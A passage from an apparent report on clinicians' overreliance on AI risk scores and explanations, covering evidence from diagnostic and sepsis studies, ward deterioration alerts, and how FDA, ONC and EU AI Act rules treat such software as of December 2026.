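One way to limit overreliance is to make clinicians record their own judgement before they see the tool's. In the skin study, half the participants answered first and then saw the AI's advice. The other half saw the advice first, then reconsidered their answer with it hidden.

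Final accuracy was about the same in both orders, but seeing the advice first increased the share of people who were right only when the AI was right, the study's definition of a deferential user. The increase averaged 8.4 percentage points among lay people, which could be chance, and reached 19 points among physicians who saw written reasons. The definition is imperfect because it also counts people who lacked the skill to answer correctly without help, which may be why deferential lay people were less accurate before they saw any advice (65.8%, compared with 72.5% for the others).

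Zewe reports that the researchers suggest a tool could require clinicians to make a diagnosis first and then point out other conditions to consider. Some clinicians already want to work this way. A doctor in the *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* study said of a patient's condition, "I still want to look through first myself".

There is also evidence against asking doctors for their own judgement first. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which suggestions improved doctors' accuracy when they arrived before the doctors had formed a hypothesis, but hardly helped afterwards. This is compatible with the evidence for asking first, because a doctor who has already chosen a diagnosis may be harder both to mislead and to correct. A hospital would therefore gain more from asking first if its tool is often wrong.

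On a ward, the method suits a nurse who opens a patient's record to review it. The software could ask how worried she is before it displays the score. It does not suit an alert, which is meant to reach someone who is not thinking about the patient. Recording a first judgement would also let the hospital measure overreliance, since otherwise nobody can tell whether a nurse followed the score or already agreed with it. The drawback is an extra step for every patient, which busy staff might learn to click through.

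### What carries over from images to risk scores

None of the image experiments tested a patient risk profile, and their figures do not transfer to one directly. A radiologist who doubts the AI can look at the scan again, but a risk score predicts something that has not happened yet, so a nurse cannot check it the same way. If the invented patient scores 27% and stays well, that does not make the score wrong, because most patients with a 27% risk stay well. Researchers can show that a risk score is wrong only by following many patients or by using a model with a known fault.

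The consequences of an error also differ. The AI systems in the skin and radiology studies were right in roughly three-quarters or more of cases, while most deterioration alerts are false alarms. If a display led staff to act on every alert, they would visit many patients who did not need it. Hospitals accept some unnecessary visits because they do much less harm than a missed deterioration.

Overreliance on a low score is more dangerous. Model B, which depends mostly on culture orders, gives only 3% to a patient with three abnormal results and no order. A nurse who trusts the 3% will not call anyone. A patient risk profile could help here, since three red results beside a very low score are a good reason to doubt it. But if a model gave too high a score to a patient with the same results, the red would make the score more convincing. A profile should therefore reduce overreliance when the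 patient's results contradict the wrong score and increase it when they seem to support it. The image experiments did not test this prediction.

Two of their lessons probably do apply. Fluent explanations can persuade people whether or not the advice is right, and that risk grows when a hospital adds text from a language model to a risk score. The same display can help one clinician and hinder another, as with the sonographers, so a hospital that tests a display on a few enthusiasts may learn little about how it will affect the rest of its staff.

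### Risk displays for sepsis, dialysis and pregnancy

*Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (2026) tested displays closer to those used on a ward. The researchers observed six intensive care teams on their rounds, then asked 25 doctors in specialist training to think aloud while choosing treatment for four real patients with sepsis. Each doctor had AI help for three patients and none for the fourth. A single model found the 100 past patients most like the current one, and seven displays presented different information drawn from that group, including how many had died, how their doctors had treated them, and which of the current patient's features were unusual.

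Mentioning a treatment in a display was enough to make more doctors consider it, whatever the display said about its merits. For a man in his seventies with too much fluid in his body, every display mentioned diuretics, drugs that remove fluid. Of the 19 doctors who saw one of these displays, 12 considered diuretics and nine prescribed them. Only one of the six doctors without AI help considered them.

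In one case, a woman in her eighties, some doctors were shown that most of their peers had not given vasopressors to similar patients. All of these doctors chose intravenous fluids. The doctors who actually treated her had given her diuretics, and extra fluid could have put her on a ventilator. Their choice was not necessarily right, but the example shows how doctors can over-rely on a true statement about what others did, even when the display makes no recommendation.

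A list of unusual features had a more promising effect. It showed that a woman in her sixties had a history of heart valve disease, which is a reason to be careful with fluids. Her latest heart scan showed no current disease. Four of the five doctors who saw the list looked for further evidence, decided that her heart could cope, and became more willing to give fluid. None of the six doctors without AI help gave her more than a litre. The list pointed to a conflict in her record, which the doctors resolved themselves, rather than explaining a score. The list of features she shared with similar patients, which resembles an ordinary feature explanation, had no visible influence on anyone.

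The researchers did not measure whether the decisions improved, which would have been hard because guidelines leave these treatment choices open. They recommend experiments that remove one piece of information at a time from the same display to find out which pieces help.

Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026), in *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, did measure accuracy. Their tool, AICare, predicts dialysis patients' risk of dying within a year and the risk of premature birth for women expecting more than one baby. It shows a graph of the patient's risk over time, the inputs that mattered most, a summary by a language model, and a comparison with other patients. Sixteen clinicians, including nurses and students, from three Chinese hospital departments each assessed five patients with AICare and five with a plain summary of the same records. The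 researchers could compare accuracy for only eight of them, all from one kidney department.

| Group | Right with AICare | Right without it |
|---|---|---|
| All eight clinicians | 29 of 40 (72.5%) | 25 of 40 (62.5%) |
| Five senior clinicians | 20 of 25 (80%) | 14 of 25 (56%) |
| Three junior clinicians | 9 of 15 (60%) | 11 of 15 (73%) |

All these differences could be due to chance, and the apparent harm to junior clinicians rests on two answers. Screen recordings of 12 clinicians do suggest that juniors checked the tool less, as senior staff inspected points on the risk graph more than three times as often. Zhu and colleagues warn that junior clinicians could come to accept the tool's output without question. This is a reasonable worry, but the study had only three junior clinicians in each of these comparisons.

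Across all 16 participants, confidence rose from 3.3 to 3.7 out of 5 and reported workload fell, both by more than chance would easily explain. Higher confidence without clearly higher accuracy is not in itself an improvement. The researchers deliberately included patients for whom the model was wrong, but they do not report accuracy separately for those patients, so we cannot tell from the study whether AICare worked like display X or display Y.

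One doctor caught an error in the language model's summary because the screen also showed the patient's values. The summary named a digestive disease as a risk factor, although the recorded value was zero, meaning that the patient did not have it. The doctor concluded that doctors cannot trust a tool that contradicts common sense.

### Alerts on the ward

Hospitals care most about whether patients do better, and the Epic Deterioration Index has produced two contrasting results. In a pilot of passive alerts, which staff had to notice for themselves, staff acknowledged only 18.6% of the alerts and did not act any sooner. *Enhancing in-Hospital Patient Safety With the Epic Deterioration Index*, a conference poster, describes what appears to be the same pilot, on a 30-bed unit between ordinary and intensive care from November 2023 to March 2024. The unit used a special patient list without pop-up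 warnings and made the charge nurse, who runs the shift, responsible for it.

The second result comes from RWJBarnabas Health, whose software notifies the rapid response team when a patient's score turns red. Perry (2026), in *RWJBarnabas AI study links early warnings to lower mortality*, reports on a study of 23,132 high-risk patients in 11 hospitals. The share who died in hospital fell from 23.1% to 18.6%, and the odds of death were 18% lower after the researchers adjusted for differences in risk.

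HIT Consultant (2026) overstates this result by calling it an 18% reduction in mortality and saying the study proved that the notifications caused it. The 18% is a reduction in the odds of death, which are the number of patients who die divided by the number who survive. A death rate of 23.1% is odds of about 0.30. Cutting those by 18% gives about 0.25, or a death rate of 19.8%, which is a reduction of about 14%. Xi (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality*, reports only an association, which is the most that a comparison of patients before and after a change can support.

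The notifications changed what staff did. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *RWJBarnabas Health AI system cuts patient deaths by 18%*, the share of high-risk stays in which staff called the rapid response team rose from 25.3% to 37.5%, while transfers to intensive care did not rise significantly. Per 1,000 high-risk stays, that is 122 more calls and, using the adjusted figure, about 33 fewer deaths. If the extra calls explained the whole improvement, they would have prevented one death for about every four calls. That would be a remarkably large effect, so other changes probably contributed.

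Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients* also credits the result to staff education, greater awareness, alerts in the record and automatic notifications working together. It quotes a researcher who attributes the benefit to "the partnership around the algorithm".

Comparing the two projects does not show whether notifications save more lives than passive displays, because the projects also differed in their hospitals, patients, training and size, and in who had to respond. They also measured different outcomes. The pilot measured how quickly staff acted on one unit, and it was too small to detect a change in deaths.

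Neither project isolates the effect of the display on decisions. In the pilot, staff seem to have missed or ignored most alerts, so the result reflects whether they paid attention to the alerts more than whether they understood the explanations. At RWJBarnabas, the notification included the main reason for the alert, but no hospital sent the same notification to the same team without a reason. Deaths might have fallen just as much if the reason had been left out.

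The earlier Stanford study of the index was better at ruling out other causes. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* compares patients who scored just above the alert threshold with those who scored just below it. The two groups are much alike, except that only the higher scores trigger an alert, so a sudden difference in outcomes at the threshold is probably due to the intervention. But the intervention combined the alert with a structured discussion between nurses and doctors, and the method cannot separate their effects.

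A trial of CONCERN, another early warning system, comes closer to testing the effect of displaying a score. According to Syfrah's copy of the trial's registration, the software ran in both groups, but only the intervention group's care teams saw its notifications. Across 60,893 hospital stays, patients whose teams saw the notifications had a 35.6% lower risk of death and 11.2% shorter stays. Because the trial assigned groups at random, this is stronger evidence than a before-and-after comparison.

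CONCERN bases its warnings on patterns in nurses' record-keeping that suggest they are worried about a patient. The culture orders at Duke raised the problem that a score may only tell physicians what they already suspect. A score built on clinicians' behaviour can still be useful if it reaches someone else, and CONCERN passes a nurse's worry on to the rest of the team, who may not share it yet.

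Even this trial compares a notification with no notification, so it does not show whether giving reasons works better than showing the score alone. To find out, a hospital group could send every rapid response team the same alerts at the same threshold and randomly assign wards to see the score alone, the score with a patient risk profile, or the score with a model explanation. Besides deaths, the researchers would need to count the false alarms that staff acted on and the deteriorating patients whom staff overlooked because of a low score.

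## Does showing the patient's data satisfy regulators?

American and European law sets out what clinicians must be able to see and check when software advises them, and several of these rules changed in 2026. A patient risk profile meets only a small part of these requirements, because most concern the model or the evidence behind it.

### When software counts as a medical device

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States, including a good deal of medical software. In 2016 Congress passed the 21st Century Cures Act, which took some decision support out of the FDA's reach. The agency explains how it interprets the exemption in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance that it issued on 29 January. Software escapes device regulation only if it meets all four of these criteria:

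1. It does not acquire or analyse medical images, or signals such as a heart trace.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's test results or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or offers recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It enables that professional to review the basis for the recommendations independently, so that they do not have to rely mainly on the software when deciding about a patient.

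The guidance is not binding, and a developer may meet the law in another way.

A panel that only displays the invented patient's results does not have to pass this test, because the FDA does not count software as decision support if it only displays or prints medical information. If the panel adds a risk score, the software is also analysing her results, and the fourth criterion then applies, which is whether a clinician can review the basis for the score.

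### What the FDA wants a clinician to be able to review

The FDA recommends a list of disclosures under the fourth criterion, which developers can make on the screen or in the product's labelling. The table compares these disclosures with a profile that shows the hypothetical patient's 27% risk beside her lactate, breathing rate and temperature in red.

| What the FDA recommends disclosing | Does the profile supply it? |
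|---|---|
| Intended use, intended users and patient population | No |
| The required inputs, how to obtain them, why they are relevant and what quality they need | Partly: it shows results, but not which ones the model uses |
| The general approach, such as statistical modelling or an expert panel | No |
| The data used to develop the tool, so that clinicians can compare those patients with their own | No |
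| The results of validation studies, including weak or untested groups | No |
| Relevant information about this patient | Yes |
| Missing, corrupted or unexpected input values | Only if the display marks them |

The FDA writes that patient information can help professionals understand the basis of a recommendation, but that they will also benefit from seeing how the software applied its logic to the patient, for example by matching her data to the criteria in a guideline. Unlike the NEWS2 chart, a profile beside a neural network's score doesn't show this.

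Most of the missing items are the same for every patient, so a developer can put them in a label like Duke's model facts sheet. A profile and a good label would therefore cover nearly everything in the table without explaining any individual score. Two of the FDA's examples suggest how far that would go toward satisfying the agency.

The first is a tool for people with the lung condition chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. It uses a patient's age and average daily steps to list options for follow-up. The screen names both inputs and gives the measurement date, and a short summary describes how the software uses the inputs. It also compares the patient with similar people and points out limitations such as days with no step count. The FDA accepts that a clinician can review this. Because the tool has only two inputs, showing the patient's data comes close to showing the model, provided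 that the display labels the data as inputs.

The second example is on the FDA's list of software that remains a device, which the consultancy Innolitics transcribes in *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026). The tool reads a woman's record after her yearly mammogram and suggests follow-up options. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from ten sites, and its label states the purpose, the users and the patient population. Its use is not urgent, but the FDA still considers it a device for three reasons taken together: the developer does not adequately disclose the inputs, gives too little detail about the development and validation data, and does not show which key variables influenced the recommendations.

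A patient risk profile would not fix the third problem. It could list the woman's previous results and family history, but a doctor would not know which of them had influenced the recommendation. A list of Shapley values might be enough, although the FDA does not say how a developer should identify the key variables. Because the agency gives its three reasons together, the example does not show whether a tool with a good label would pass without identifying the key variables.

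The FDA expects adequate background information in plain language, however complex the software is and whether or not it is proprietary. A vendor therefore cannot claim the exemption if it withholds this information as a trade secret. It does not have to publish its model's weights, though, because the FDA allows a developer to summarise its general approach and lists "AI/ML techniques" as one of its examples.

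### The same prediction over two time spans

A tool's explanation sometimes does not affect whether the FDA oversees it as a device. In one FDA example, software predicts a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood marker of heart strain. The FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements against such a tool, but it still oversees the same software as a device if it predicts an event in the next 24 hours.

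The FDA treats the first tool leniently but does not fully exempt it. The agency reads the third criterion as excluding software that gives one specific output instead of options. In practice, it makes an exception, which it calls enforcement discretion, when only one output is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria.

Two similar examples are closer to our surgical patient. The same leniency applies to software that estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant to help with planning, but not to software that predicts death in hospital from nearly live measurements and is meant to trigger immediate action.

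The cardiovascular pair has the same inputs, and the developer could give clinicians identical information about the model. The FDA treats the two differently because it considers a professional making a critical, time-sensitive decision unlikely to have enough time to review the basis of a recommendation, so software for such decisions cannot meet the fourth criterion.

The FDA connects this to overreliance, which it calls automation bias. It describes two kinds of error, following wrong advice and failing to act because the software gave no prompt. A nurse who trusted model B's 3% would make the second kind. The FDA says urgency makes automation bias worse because people have less time to consider other information.

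That is plausible, but the FDA cites only a 2004 conference paper in support, on time-critical decision support and published by an American aerospace institute. The image experiments described earlier did not compare hurried and unhurried decisions.

The rule also doesn't depend on how long a review would take. A nurse can check a NEWS2 total in well under a minute, but an automatic alert based on that total would presumably fail the fourth criterion because the alert supports an urgent decision. The FDA could reply that checking a sum is different from reviewing the evidence for the thresholds, which nobody does at the bedside.

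The FDA moved the time limit from the third criterion to the fourth in 2026 but still did not say when a decision is "time critical", the law firm Covington notes in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). A 24-hour prediction counts as time critical and a 90-day prediction does not. The Zurich tool, which predicts a brain complication within 48 hours, would probably count too, but a developer could not be certain from these examples.

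The answer is clearer for ward tools. The FDA's list of devices includes software that analyses a patient's information to detect sepsis and alerts a professional, and software that looks for deterioration in hourly pulse and oxygen readings. Displaying information about the patient or the model would not exempt these alerts from regulation. Duke's developers worked with officials so that Sepsis Watch would count as decision support, but under the 2026 examples a tool like it would probably be a device.

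The fourth criterion therefore makes explanation an alternative to FDA oversight. The FDA does not regulate the software as a device if clinicians can check its reasoning for themselves. Otherwise, the developer has to meet device requirements, which can include clearance or approval before sale. This is similar to the Sepsis Watch team's comparison with laboratory tests.

### The label that American regulators are removing

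A second set of American rules covers health record software. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the federal health department, certifies this software, and hospitals need certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes. According to Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026), developers must disclose information about predictive tools they supply as part of certified software. The duty would therefore not cover a tool that a hospital built for itself.

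According to Nonalgorithmic's blog post about the rule, *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), developers have had to provide 31 "source attributes" since January 2025. These cover the tool's developer and funding, its purpose and intended patients, its known limits, its training data, its validation results, and the plans for upkeep and monitoring. Developers also have to manage the tools' risks.

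A patient risk profile includes none of these attributes. They describe the tool in general, so they would be the same for every patient on the ward. A hospital could learn a good deal from them about whether to believe a score of 27%, but not why this patient got it.

ASTP/ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* originally proposed removing 34 of the office's 60 certification criteria and all of the "model card" requirements, the office's name for these disclosures. ONC published the final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), on 28 October. According to Nonalgorithmic, it removes only 14 criteria but still ends both the 31 attributes and the risk-management duty. The change takes effect on 28 December, so the old requirements still apply as of 5 December 2026.

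ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the model cards while caring for patients, that compliance costs discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and for the federal rule against discrimination in health care. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports estimated savings of $1.55 billion from the whole rule, not just from dropping the model cards.

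The first argument is a good reason not to count on labels at the bedside. The interviews at Duke also suggest that giving staff performance figures does not ensure that they absorb them. But a large majority of public comments opposed the removal, and some pointed out that the people who need the labels are the hospital committees that choose, buy and monitor the tools. How often nurses open a model card is therefore poor evidence of its value to the committees.

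The argument about the FDA is only partly right, because the FDA treats sepsis alerts as devices, but Nonalgorithmic writes that many of the tools inside health records fall outside its review. Hospitals will have to ask for the information about those tools themselves, and Nonalgorithmic suggests writing the 31 attributes into purchase contracts and renewing the demand with every update. Some developers will still have a reason to publish similar facts, because a vendor that wants the exemption has to meet the FDA's fourth criterion, which covers much of the same information.

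### What the EU AI Act requires, and when

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, applies its main requirements to "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk because Annex III of the Act lists its use, and that list includes the triage of emergency patients. It can also be high-risk because it is, or is a safety component of, a product that needs an independent assessment before sale, such as a medical device. European device law requires that assessment for most software that informs diagnosis or treatment, so a deterioration score on a ward would normally be high-risk for the second reason.

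Article 13 requires developers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for deployers (the organisations that use them, such as hospitals) to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Developers must also supply instructions that cover the system's purpose, accuracy, known risks and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups and its input data. The instructions must describe any technical features that help to explain the output, but only "where applicable". A developer could read that as permission to offer no such features, while a regulator could argue that staff cannot interpret a score without them.

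Article 14 of the AI Act requires human oversight. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand what it can and cannot do, interpret its output correctly, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or override the output. Concern about automation bias also led the FDA to keep urgent software under regulation, but the AI Act addresses it by setting design requirements for developers.

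Neither article requires a display of the patient's results. One might still help with Article 14, since a nurse who sees that the pulse of 104 came from a loose sensor has a good reason to override the score. It would do little for Article 13, because the same three red results could appear beside a score from model A or model B.

Under Article 86, someone who is subject to a decision based on the output of an Annex III system can ask the deployer for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the decision and the main elements of the decision itself. This right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

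A hospital could answer much of such a request without examining how the model works. It could say that the software put the patient in a low-risk band, that the triage nurse found normal vital signs and agreed, and that the patient therefore waited four hours. A description of the patient comes closer to satisfying this provision than any other, because the provision requires an explanation of the decision, not of the calculation. However, our surgical patient could not normally use it, because it applies to systems that are high-risk under Annex III, and her ward's score would be high-risk as a medical device.

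Almost none of this applies yet. The EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus regulation, which came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Garrigues' *AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*, six days before many of the high-risk duties would have begun. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the delay covers Chapter III, sections 1 to 3, which include Articles 13 and 14. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* gives the old and new dates.

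| High-risk systems | Old date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Annex III uses, such as emergency triage | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The delay does not directly cover Article 86, which is in a different chapter, so its original starting date of 2 August 2026 appears to stand. But Article 86 applies only to high-risk systems, and the article that defines them is in the delayed part. If a patient made a request in December 2026, the hospital would probably argue that no system counts as high-risk until December 2027, so the right does not yet apply.

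Even in 2028, the duties for medical devices may be lighter than Articles 13 and 14 suggest. Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, written before the final vote, describes a way to limit the Act's requirements where product laws already contain equivalent rules, and gives medical devices as an example. Until 2028, European hospitals have to rely on device law for information about the tools they buy.

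### The patient, the model or the evidence

A clinician who asks why a patient is flagged red may want an explanation of the patient, the model or the evidence. The rules differ in which of these they cover.

| Rule | What it mainly asks for | Position of a ward sepsis alert on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| FDA's fourth criterion | All three, with the most detail on the evidence | Cannot meet it, because the decision is urgent |
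| American certification rules | The evidence | Apply until 28 December, if the tool comes with certified software |
| AI Act, Article 13 | The evidence, and enough about the model to interpret its output | Expected to apply from August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 14 | The model's abilities and limits | Expected to apply from August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The decision about the person | Does not normally cover it |

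Regulators thus mostly expect an explanation to provide evidence about the tool, including who it is for, what data its developers used and how well it performed. That is sensible for a hospital choosing a tool, and it fits the finding that clinicians often care more about whether a score is right than how it was produced. The patient's data are only one of several items that count under the FDA's criterion.

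The rules are weakest in what they require developers to show about the model. The FDA's mammography example comes closest to requiring an explanation of an individual result, since the FDA faults the developer for not showing the key variables. But none of these rules includes a test of whether the listed variables moved the score. Suppose a developer sold a tool for non-urgent use that depended on doctors' orders as heavily as model B does, but listed lactate, breathing rate and fever as its key variables. Clinicians would find the list convincing, and an official who read only the label would have no reason to object. The error would show up only if someone tested the model with and without the order.
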